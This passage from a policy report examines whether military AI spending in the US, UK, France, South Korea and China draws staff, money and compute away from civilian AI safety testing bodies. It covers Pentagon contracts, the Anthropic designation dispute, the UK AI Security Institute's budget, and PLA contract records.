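The $200 million is a ceiling, and initial commitments could be much smaller. The Pentagon committed about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement. Even the full amount was modest relative to most of the companies' revenue. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so the ceiling came to $100 million a year, about 2% of the $5 billion in annualised revenue it announced in August 2025. OpenAI's agreement was for about one year, and the ceiling was also about 2% of its annualised revenue at the time. The amount was negligible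 for Google.

xAI was the exception. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company expected revenue of about $500 million that year, so $100 million a year from the Pentagon would have been a fifth as much again. A young company in that position has a stronger reason to accept a defence customer's terms than Google does.

The agreements were "other transactions", a type of contract exempt from many of the usual federal purchasing rules. Bowne recommended that the Pentagon use them more, because AI firms prefer contracts they can negotiate and revise as they learn what works. Negotiation also lets a company ask for limits on how the military uses its models, though the military can refuse.

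### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and Anthropic went to court.

The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 13 October,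 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* in The Next Web (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a reasonable argument that it should decide how the military uses AI, because elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces act. Khlaaf and West, who are critics of military AI, also object to companies setting their own safety targets. A commander would have good reason to worry if a supplier could switch off a system during an operation.

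But the Pentagon could have dealt with that worry by buying from another company. The designation goes further, because it can discourage other contractors from using Anthropic's products and shows the remaining suppliers what could happen if they refuse. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also favours models without limits on lawful military use, so the demand extends beyond Anthropic. Together, the designation and the strategy are clear evidence that the government has used procurement to pressure companies over their safeguards.

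The pressure was on contract limits, which are only one kind of safeguard. A company can remove a clause about surveillance and still test its models for deception as carefully as before. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to more than contract limits, since developers also influence their models when they train them to refuse dangerous requests or when they fix faults after release. If military buyers treated that influence as a threat, they might ask for versions that the developer can't easily correct. The rulings don't require this, and a sensible contract could let the military approve each change first.

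Anthropic was still resisting the pressure in mid-November. Companies that depend more on defence work might give way sooner, or drop such limits before anyone asks. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because there is no dispute to report when a company never proposes a restriction.

The quarrel may also have contributed to Burns's removal from CAISI, the civilian testing centre, by adding to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Transformer doesn't say where that hostility came from. If the quarrel did contribute, a civilian body lost its director partly because of a defence dispute, without any money being moved.

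### Did the contracts change the size of safety teams?

No published evidence links the defence contracts to the size of company safety teams. Olson counted safety staff at these four companies only once, when all of them already had defence contracts, so there is no earlier count or company without a contract to compare them with.

Any effect on safety work depends on which staff the companies assigned to the contracts. At $1 million per person, $100 million a year would pay for 100 people, and the $2 million first committed to OpenAI would pay for two. If a company drew the 100 from all its teams in proportion to their size, about three would come from safety, because safety staff are about 3% of the four companies' workforce. If the Pentagon mainly wanted experts in attacking and testing models, most of the 100 might come from safety teams, which would be a large loss for any one company.

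Military contracts could also enlarge safety teams. A military customer that demands reliable models gives a company a reason to hire more testers, and the company could use their methods on its civilian products. To test this, researchers would need yearly counts of safety staff, using one definition, and the hours those staff spent on defence projects. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might then offer a useful comparison, if its military work shrank while its rivals' continued. But Anthropic was growing so fast in 2026 that its safety team could easily have grown for unrelated reasons.

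## What has happened in the United Kingdom?

In 2026 the British government cut other departments' capital budgets to pay for the armed forces, which will probably cost civilian science about £1 billion over four years. Yet the AI Security Institute, the country's civilian body for testing AI, gained £120 million in the Budget that deepened those cuts. Ministers presented that money as protection against security threats, which may be why the institute did better than the rest of science.

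### The institute's money, staff and grants

The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million of initial funding, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. It has since reported having more than 100, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to publicly funded compute worth over £1 billion.

In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation of 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about a sixth less than £66 million did in 2025/26.

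HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million a year later, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers, which adds to civilian capacity in universities and non-profits:

| Programme | Money | Subject |
|---|---|---|
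| Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | up to £8.5 million | Risks from AI across society and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million, up to £200,000 per project | Preventing misuse and protecting critical systems |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | Keeping AI systems under control and true to their developers' intentions |

Part of the Alignment Project's £27 million comes from companies and charities, including OpenAI, rather than from public funds. The project is the clearest sign that the institute pays for work with no immediate military use. A proof that a training method produces honest models would help an army too, but a defence ministry with urgent needs would be unlikely to fund it first.

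### What the armed forces are spending

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 committed the Ministry of Defence to spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on new technology. It also promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and a new body, UK Defence Innovation, with its own budget of at least £400 million a year. In its first year, UK Defence Innovation put more than £142 million into drones and anti-drone weapons.

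A year later, *The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) set out spending for the four years to 2029/30. Only £300 million of it is specifically for AI:

| Programme | Four-year spending |
|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID, which builds AI tools for the front line in short sprints | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER and related work on AI for decisions | £100 million |
| AI to help army commanders | £80 million |
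| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million |
| Total labelled as AI | £300 million |
| UK Defence Innovation | £1.6 billion |
| Digital targeting web | £1.8 billion |
| Autonomous systems | over £5 billion |

The last three rows can overlap, and they include boats, aircraft and networks as well as software. UK Defence Innovation's £1.6 billion averages £400 million a year, the same as its original minimum, so this part of the budget has not grown in cash terms.

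On the narrow measure, civilian and military spending are close. The labelled AI programmes will cost £75 million a year, compared with £60 million for the institute before its increase and perhaps £100 million after it. On the broad measure, spending on autonomous systems alone is more than twenty times the institute's original £240 million. The relevant figure for the labour market lies between the two measures, because the Ministry of Defence says AI will also feature in many programmes that don't carry the label.

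Even the small programmes could matter to a field this size. If a third of the £75 million went to specialists at a full cost of £200,000 each, it would pay for 125 people, more than the 100 or so technical staff the institute has reported. The ministry plans to expand its Defence AI Centre and to work with universities and companies to "identify, attract and train" the people it needs. It also calls compute a "critical limiting factor". Both statements suggest more competition for the people and compute that safety researchers use, though the training could also increase the supply of specialists.

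AI is a tiny part of the military build-up. The Ministry of Defence's budget is due to rise from £53.9 billion in 2023–24 to £79.1 billion in 2029–30, a 27% rise after inflation. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), in *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026), puts defence spending under NATO's rules at 2.2% of GDP in 2023–24 and 2.7% from 2027–28. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) notes that this measure includes some non-military security and intelligence work, and estimates that the defence budget itself will be just under 2.3% of GDP in 2029.

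### Who paid for it?

The plan gave the Ministry of Defence £15 billion more over four years than it had expected. UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded* lists where the first £10.3 billion came from, and the October 2026 Budget settled the remaining £4.7 billion:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1% cut to departments' capital budgets | £4 billion |
| Further cuts to energy projects | £2 billion |
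| Further cuts to roads | up to £0.7 billion |
| Costs moved to the Treasury, and savings and land sales within defence | £3.4 billion |
| Second 1% cut to departments' capital budgets, from 2027–28 | £3 billion |
| Other changes to capital budgets | £1.7 billion |

About £9.7 billion of the £15 billion, nearly two-thirds, comes from other departments' capital budgets. The Defence Secretary told MPs in the *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* that ministers chose capital to protect day-to-day spending on frontline services. British public accounts treat research as capital, so this choice left research exposed to cuts, along with roads and power projects.

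The loss to science is unusually well documented. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) quotes the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, as saying that "an element of funding for the defence package" had to come from the old budget of the science department, DSIT. Reynolds's department took over science after the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). Reynolds's department has a four-year capital budget of £62 billion. Taking 1% from all four years and another 1% from the last three gives roughly the £1 billion loss that Coe estimates.

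This is crowding out through the public budget, and a minister's statement supports that conclusion. It is less clear how much of the savings will come from AI safety, because the department had not decided where to make them and might not do so before the 2027 spending review. Most of its capital goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of university research. If UKRI takes a proportionate share of the cut, it will lose about £680 million of the £38.6 billion it expected, and university groups that study AI safety will face stiffer competition for grants.

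The same percentages would cost the AI Security Institute about £4 million over four years, and its extra £120 million is nearly thirty times that. Other public AI work has been growing too. DSIT increased one of its budgets by £150.3 million in 2026–27, mainly for investment in British AI companies and for the AI Research Resource, which provides public supercomputers for researchers. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government planned to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold.

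Defence spending did not cause every cut to British science in 2026. Nine days after the defence plan came out, Times Higher Education's *Hundreds of science jobs cut as STFC unveils austerity plan* (2026) reported that the Science and Technology Facilities Council would reduce its annual spending by £162 million by 2029–30. Although the timing looks suspicious, UKRI's chief executive blamed the council's own costs, including energy prices and exchange rates that had added more than £50 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come*. Attributing the whole £162 million to defence spending would therefore exaggerate its effect.

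Science and defence did not compete as directly a year earlier. In the 2025 spending review, defence received the largest annual increase of any department, at 3.6% (Wellcome's *Spending review 2025*). But the science department and the Ministry of Defence were the only two whose published research budgets rose in cash terms, according to CaSE's *R&D in the 2025 Spending Review*. The science department's rose by 9% over four years, which the Academy of Social Sciences' *Policy update* (2025) described as close to a freeze after inflation. Ministers favoured science and defence research over other departments' research until they needed more money for defence than they had planned.

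The pressure is likely to continue. Britain has promised to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence by 2035, which the IFS says will cost about £25 billion a year more than current plans. Paxton, of the Institute for Government think tank, supports funding the defence plan but calls across-the-board capital cuts bad fiscal policy. Such cuts take the same percentage from a valuable laboratory as from a failing project.

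The Conservative opposition would go further. Rathbone (2026), in *Conservative Party plans highlight the shifting political landscape for UK R&D*, describes a proposal to move £6 billion of government research money into buying military drones, and calculates that the party's plans would cut UKRI's budget by more than 20%.

### Why did "Safety" become "Security"?

DSIT (2025) announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 and linked its work to "bolstering our national security". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team and a closer partnership with the national security community, according to the announcement as reprinted by ADS, a defence trade body (*UK AI Security Institute established*). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's researchers were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias.

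The government may have been turning a civilian safety body towards defence. Or security may have given ministers a reason to keep funding it when "safety" had become unfashionable, especially in Washington.

The institute's research topics support the second interpretation. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for teams on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks, as one would expect of a security body, but it also wanted people to study alignment, the control of AI agents, and how AI influences people. Its featured publications included both a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people and a test of hacking ability, which found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

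Job adverts and featured papers are a rough guide to an organisation's work, because they leave out unpublished projects and don't show how many people each team has. The institute's website might look much the same if half its staff had moved to classified projects. Still, a body that mainly served defence would have little reason to recruit an engineering lead for research on human influence or to run a grant programme on alignment.

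The taskforce also had links with the security services from the beginning. In September 2023, long before the change of name, its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The new name emphasized this existing relationship. Much of what the government means by security is not military. For example, the criminal misuse team works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

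The budget is weaker evidence that the name protected the institute. In the first long-term settlement after the change, its annual budget fell from £66 million to £60 million. The large increase came twenty months later, after a change of prime minister and a year of alarming AI incidents, so a body called the AI Safety Institute might have received it too. But HM Treasury listed the £120 million under "AI Security", among measures against cyberattacks and biological threats. Janes reports that John Healey, the chancellor who approved it, had resigned as defence secretary in June because he thought the defence plan's funding was too low. He was probably easier to persuade with an argument about security than one about safety.

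On balance, the security case seems to have helped the institute, a civilian body, keep its funding and most of its research topics. But it makes it harder to justify research that is hard to describe as security. The institute can justify work on deceptive AI agents because such an agent might attack a power grid, but it has no similar argument for studying whether models treat job applicants unfairly. Kyle's remarks about bias suggest that the government had already accepted this drawback.

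### New competitors for the same people

The October package could make hiring harder for the institute, for reasons that have little to do with the armed forces. It included £165 million for biosecurity (£100 million of it for a new AI Biosecurity Lab), £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that searches critical infrastructure for software flaws. The total, £295 million, is almost as much as the military's programmes labelled as AI will cost over four years.

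Like the institute, the new bodies will want biologists who understand AI and engineers who can find and exploit software flaws. The Ministry of Defence is also building a laboratory for research on biological threats at Porton Down, the home of its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). A biologist with a high security clearance may soon be able to choose between the institute, the new civilian lab and Dstl. If that biologist left the institute, only a move to Dstl would reduce civilian safety capacity, and the public would still benefit from better protection against disease.

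The biosecurity lab will bring some resources of its own, because OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. With these credits, it can run a great deal of AI work without renting compute at market prices.

### What civilian and defence researchers share

The most direct link between military and civilian AI work is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.2 million. It studies how to protect AI systems from attack and how hostile states might use AI. Its partners include GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, Dstl, the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Academics there can learn which attacks worry the intelligence agencies, and the agencies can draw on university expertise without hiring the researchers.

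Civilian benefits from LASR, like those from DARPA's programmes, depend on what its researchers can publish. Its initial funding was only about an eighth of the institute's budget for 2025/26, so LASR is unlikely to deplete the civilian field or change it greatly.

Dstl became a partner of the institute when the institute was renamed in 2025. Its long experience of chemical and biological weapons complements the institute's knowledge of how to get dangerous information out of a language model. Because the institute can consult Dstl's scientists, it needs fewer weapons experts of its own. For most of its work this is cheaper than competing to hire them, but it also leaves a civilian body dependent on a military laboratory for part of its judgement about risk.

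Military and civilian computing are more clearly separate. Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the AI Research Resource, belongs to the University of Bristol and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Academics and small companies apply for time on it, and the AI Security Institute has priority. The Ministry of Defence is building its own "Secret Cloud" for classified data, so military projects have less reason to use Isambard-AI. The institute's priority may affect other users more than military demand does. When the institute needs thousands of chips for an urgent evaluation, a university group has to wait, and that group's work could also be safety research.

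The AI Security Institute's staff have closer ties to central government and the technology industry than to the armed forces. The institute says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community, while its technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profits. These moves have added people to the civilian side, though the institute doesn't say how many.

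The best-documented case is Jade Leung, who works for both the institute and the government's AI Taskforce. She led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, and also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This taskforce is separate from the military's Taskforce RAID. Her second job gives the institute someone close to the prime minister at a useful time, since Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that peers were pressing the government to explain how it would fund AI and science without DSIT. But it also takes up some of her time, and she is one of the few people in Britain who have run a large AI testing team.

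## What do France, South Korea, China and Israel show?

In France, South Korea, China and Israel, many of the same institutions supply people for both military and civilian AI work. Shared staff and joint projects are therefore easier to find there than a clear case of civilian testers losing out to the armed forces. France has the fullest public record of the four. China keeps much of its military research secret, and in South Korea and Israel conscription influences where young engineers start their careers.

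### France's defence agency and its evaluation institute

The French armed forces ministry created its AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024. The agency has built a chatbot for the ministry and works with the army on tools such as a gun that helps soldiers aim at drones. It had 105 staff in January 2025 and planned to have 300 by 2026, according to a parliamentary hearing with its director, Bertrand Rondepierre (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

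France's military planning law provides about €2 billion for defence AI from 2024 to 2030, an average of €286 million a year. AMIAD controls only part of this, because many programmes remain with the ministry's procurement agency. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* puts AMIAD's budget at €300 million. This is close to the yearly average for all defence AI, so the figure may cover the whole effort, or several years of AMIAD's spending.

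According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the €2 billion also covers uses including intelligence, cybersecurity, maintenance, navigation and imagery, but none of it is earmarked for AI that helps commanders. The amendment would reserve €500 million for that purpose. Different uses of AI can therefore compete for money even within defence.

The civilian counterpart is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which opened on 31 January 2025. The government assembled it from four existing bodies, as LNE (2025) explained:

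- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computing
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit that provides technical expertise on digital regulation

This gave INESIA experienced staff from the start. LNE alone had worked on AI testing for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations.

INESIA is civilian, but it is close to the security services. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers it together with an office of the economy ministry. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, published in December 2026, describes work on cyberattacks, AI agents, chemical and biological dangers, and the manipulation of information. All of this work is meant to help the state respond to national security threats, though it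 also supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

ANSSI gives no budget or headcount for the institute. Adding up the workforces of the four member bodies would greatly overstate its size, because most of their employees do other work.

In September 2026 Inria launched a related €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). If a researcher costs €100,000 a year, this would pay for 27 researchers for five years. France's defence AI funding is almost 150 times as large, although little of it is for evaluation.

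### Has French defence spending displaced evaluation?

Budget papers suggest that the priority given to defence may have helped INESIA. The Sénat found that, excluding staff costs, the SGDSN was the only part of the prime minister's services to get more money in 2026. It gained €10.2 million, in line with that priority.

Another Sénat paper shows that the SGDSN was also due to gain 18 posts in 2026, while three other bodies under the prime minister lost 25. The planning commission and the public service institute lost ten each, and the government information service lost five. These civilian losses offset the growth of a security body, but none of the three bodies tests AI, and the SGDSN helps to run INESIA. The papers don't say whether any of the new posts were for AI evaluation.

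Civilian AI money is harder to follow. In *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, Boero (2026) found that the €655 million for AI that the prime minister promised in June 2026 did not clearly appear in the 2027 budget bill. The government may not have dropped the promise, because the money was to come from France 2030, a state investment programme that also pays for Inria's evaluation research. It could therefore reach researchers without its own line in the annual budget.

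Some of the delay in France's civilian AI policy had nothing to do with the armed forces. The Court of Auditors found that France had no national AI coordinator for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026, according to a text published by the Assemblée nationale. The court also found that the government had barely implemented several priorities of its AI strategy, including training. A shortage of specialists caused by weak training could easily look like one caused by military hiring.

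### Do AMIAD and INESIA recruit the same people?

AMIAD and INESIA want many of the same skills. AMIAD (2024) set out to hire AI engineers, software developers and researchers, and INESIA depends on researchers and engineers at its member bodies. Rondepierre told MPs that AMIAD also audits AI tools from outside suppliers for security and "alignment" before using them, so a good evaluator could work for either organisation.

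AMIAD's research centre is on the École polytechnique campus at Palaiseau, near Paris, where Inria also has a centre. One aim of the AMIAD centre is to interest talented young people in defence AI, according to the ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025).

Because the civil service has few AI specialists, AMIAD recruits mostly from outside it. Rondepierre said that salary was no longer an obstacle thanks to new pay scales from the government's digital directorate, though AMIAD still couldn't match private employers. Other ministries can presumably use the same scales, so AMIAD probably doesn't outbid INESIA's members by much. It attracts people in other ways, such as sending some of its experts to sea on a warship, and Rondepierre was amazed by how many people applied without much advertising.

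How many people INESIA might lose depends on where AMIAD's recruits come from, which nobody has published. AMIAD expected to have 115 staff in early 2025 and needed 185 more to reach 300. About three-quarters of its hires are technical, so about 139 of the 185 would be. If one in ten of those came from INESIA's member bodies, they would lose 14 people. That loss would be small for four large organisations, but serious if all 14 came from a group of 60 who test advanced models.

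AMIAD can also increase the number of specialists in France. Rondepierre came from Google DeepMind, and he described other engineers returning from foreign companies to work on national projects. Such moves don't change the number of specialists worldwide, and they reduce civilian safety capacity abroad if the engineers worked on safety there.

Rondepierre planned from the start for many of his recruits to leave for large AI companies. If 15% of a staff of 300 left each year, 45 experienced people would enter the French job market. INESIA's members could hire some of them, although Mistral AI, France's best-known AI company, would probably offer more money.

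The two sides already work together. AMIAD and all four of INESIA's member bodies contributed to a published analysis of cyber risks to AI, which 19 countries signed, according to ANSSI (2025). AMIAD also does research with Inria and two other large public research organisations, and has hired doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. In February 2026 it agreed to set up a joint robotics and drone laboratory with the engineering school ENSTA, where they will share technology and resources (Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique*).

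Cooperation can also redirect civilian staff towards military problems. In July 2026 Inria advertised a post on digital sovereignty "in the military domain" (Inria's *Research Engineer or Post Doc/ EICACS2 project* (2026)). Whoever took the job would still count as a civilian researcher at a member of INESIA. A single post is not enough evidence to show a trend.

Rondepierre saw a similar risk for AI companies. He told MPs that making them specialise too much in defence would divert them from their original business, which "would be good for nobody". He therefore wanted Mistral to keep its civilian customers. The ministry has since signed a three-year agreement with Mistral, and AMIAD oversees it, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

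Military and civilian computing are more separate. The ministry bought a classified supercomputer called Asgard, which an MP at the hearing described as the largest classified machine for AI in Europe. French academics use public machines such as Jean Zay, so they don't queue behind military projects. But the ministry still buys its chips on the same market as everyone else. It probably has little capacity to lend, since Rondepierre said that retraining a large language model for defence would occupy the ministry's entire existing machine.

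### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory. The government planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and expected to add about 20 people to ten ETRI staff after 2025 (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*). The institute started with eight people from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* reported a shortage of staff for international cooperation and safety work in general.

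That shortage is poor evidence of military hiring. Any institute that opened with eight borrowed staff would be short of people even without military hiring. The institute's offices are also in Pangyo, the centre of South Korea's software industry, where technology companies obviously compete for its recruits.

Being part of ETRI gives the safety institute easier access to experts. It can call on ETRI's researchers without hiring them, including those who, according to ETRI, spent more than five years developing an international standard for testing AI systems. The government had also relaxed its rules for public research institutes, which was expected to make it easier to recruit leading specialists (Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*). However, ETRI could call its staff back if another project became more urgent.

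The main military body is the Defence AI Center, which opened in 2024 at the Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons laboratory. The center needs engineers who can build and test AI systems, so it could compete with ETRI for them. Finding out whether it does would require tracing its recruits to their previous employers.

South Korea has plenty of money for AI in general. The government allocated 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) to AI projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). At an illustrative 200 million won per person, 30 safety staff would cost 6 billion won a year, or 0.06% of that budget. The government could double the institute without noticeably reducing other spending. If the institute stays small, the most likely reason is that ministers prefer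 to spend on AI models and data centres.

The same applies to chips. South Korea plans to obtain 260,000 advanced graphics processors and is building a National AI Computing Center. When Nvidia announced the sale in October 2025, it said that up to 50,000 would go to government projects. The other 210,000, about four-fifths, were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

Suppose the armed forces took 5,000 of the government's 50,000 chips. The safety institute would wait longer if it had to apply for the remaining 45,000 alongside universities and start-ups. If the government had reserved 50 chips for it, the military's share would not affect its access to them. Those 50 chips are 0.1% of the public allocation, but they would fill about six servers, enough for many tests on openly available models.

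### How can military service supply civilian researchers?

South Korea requires most young men to serve in the armed forces, usually for about 18 months. This takes skilled people out of civilian work even when the defence ministry spends nothing extra on AI. But men with at least a master's degree in science or engineering can apply to spend three years in an approved research post instead of serving in the armed forces.

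If 100 graduates who would otherwise work in civilian laboratories each spend a year and a half in ordinary service, the laboratories lose 150 years of work. With research posts, the laboratories lose none of that time and can count on 300 years of work from the same graduates.

The gain is smaller than 300 years because many of these graduates would have done research after ordinary service anyway. Over the same three years, they would have spent half their time in military service and half doing research, so the scheme adds 150 years. It adds civilian capacity only if the posts are civilian, since a graduate who spends the three years at a weapons company still works for defence.

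The scheme also affects who can recruit. These researchers can't easily change jobs before their service ends, so rivals would struggle to poach them from approved employers. If the AI Safety Institute could host five of them, they would make up a sixth of its planned workforce of 30. An independent safety organisation without approval would find it harder to recruit young men, because working there would not count as service.

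A graduate who spends three years testing AI agents could also become a capable evaluator. Some would stay in the field, but others would leave for better pay as soon as they were free to, so the institute might spend much of its time training people for technology companies.

### Who does military AI work in China?

China's leaders have long wanted the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, but the main direction of sharing has changed. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state weapons companies to make civilian goods as well, which was closer to crowding in for civilians. The newer policy of military-civil fusion, which became central under Xi Jinping, aims mainly to give the People's Liberation Army (PLA) access to civilian technology. Under this policy, the government asks civilian universities and companies to do more military work.

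The best public evidence on who does this work comes from contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. At least one of the contracts went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers then looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more:

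| Type of organisation | Most frequent winner | Total known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

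State-owned companies earned the most, but companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts (764). Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and many advertise technology with both civilian and military uses, so the same engineers may work on both.

Research institutions won 423 contracts. About half of these went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with close ties to the arms industry. The rest went to other institutions, many of them civilian. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 AI contracts with the military in the two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. These contracts included work on tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

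The same institution can do both military work and safety research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation won five of the PLA's contracts, including one for algorithms to process audio. Zeng Yi, one of China's best-known researchers on AI ethics and safety, has long been a professor there. The contracts don't show that he or his group did any military work. But the two kinds of research may draw on the same students, equipment and administrators, and a director who wanted more military income could shift resources without announcing it.

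The known contracts would occupy relatively few researchers. More than a third of those won by research institutions have no published value, but if these are worth as much on average as the rest, the 423 contracts total about $68 million. At an illustrative $80,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for about 430 people over the two years. That is a small number in a country with many thousands of AI researchers, though it would be large if many of them came from the few groups that study safety.

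Some of the contracts pay for testing. One was for a method to measure how well a Rainbow-4 drone's sensors perform. Work like this could train people in evaluation, although the method itself would have few civilian uses.

### How far can anyone trust the open records?

PLA contract notices are good evidence that particular organisations have done military AI work, because a university has no obvious reason to appear in a notice for a contract it didn't win. They are much weaker evidence of how much military AI work China does, because they exclude classified contracts and their known value of $535.5 million is tiny compared with a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

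The missing contracts may also differ from the published ones. The most sensitive projects are likely to be classified and probably go mostly to established state companies. If so, the open records exaggerate the role of newcomers. But McFaul and colleagues point out that winning a public contract can lead to private invitations to bid for others, so some newcomers work on unpublished contracts too.

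The ownership data is also weak. The researchers counted a company as non-state if it didn't report state ownership, but they say many such companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, for example, was part of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners included iFlytek executives. A count of "private" suppliers therefore doesn't measure how many are independent.

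Trends are less reliable than the list of winners. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this an increase of 16%, but their figures give 20%. They are missing some contracts from January to April 2023, so they can't compare the two full years. More notices could also mean more openness rather than more buying.

An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The increase from 343 to the newer study's 2,857 can't serve as a longer-term growth rate, because it comes partly from a difference in what the studies counted. *Harnessed Lightning* considered only equipment and included purchases by state-owned defence companies, while the newer study covers goods and services that the PLA bought.

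Contract records also leave out some military uses of civilian talent. Another CSET study, summarised on CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* page, found that six Chinese universities had ties to state-sponsored hacking teams, ranging from recruitment to running cyber operations. Civilian evaluators of AI hacking need the same skills as these teams, but a student who joined one would not appear in a procurement notice.

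### Who does civilian safety research in China?

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and China has no single government testing institute like Britain's. France's INESIA is also a network of existing organisations, but the French government set it up and put two of its own offices in charge.

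In its first months the association did more to introduce Chinese experts to foreign ones than to do research, which is left to its members. Chinese groups publish papers on alignment, attacks against language models and tests for dangerous abilities, and foreign researchers can read and use them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has tested models for risks that include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

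CnAISDA is a network with no clear headcount of its own, and adding up its members' staff would be as misleading as it is for INESIA. Without yearly counts of the people who work on safety, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese safety research grew or shrank as military contracts increased.

Published papers are a partial substitute, but they don't show why a researcher stopped publishing. A move to a classified project would look the same as a move to a company that doesn't publish. Growth in the field could also hide many departures. If 100 safety researchers published two papers each one year, and 20 then left for military work while 40 newcomers arrived and published at the same rate, the annual total would rise from 200 to 240.

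One kind of displacement is easier in China than in the other three countries, because the state strongly influences universities, companies and research priorities. It could tell a laboratory to take on military work without outbidding anyone. It could also expand safety research quickly if leaders decided that dangerous AI threatened the country. But the contracts show that many organisations compete for military work willingly. In total, 3,789 organisations bid, more than twice as many as won anything, and suppliers can gain subsidies, prestige and higher profits than they would make from civilian customers.

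### Israel's technical units

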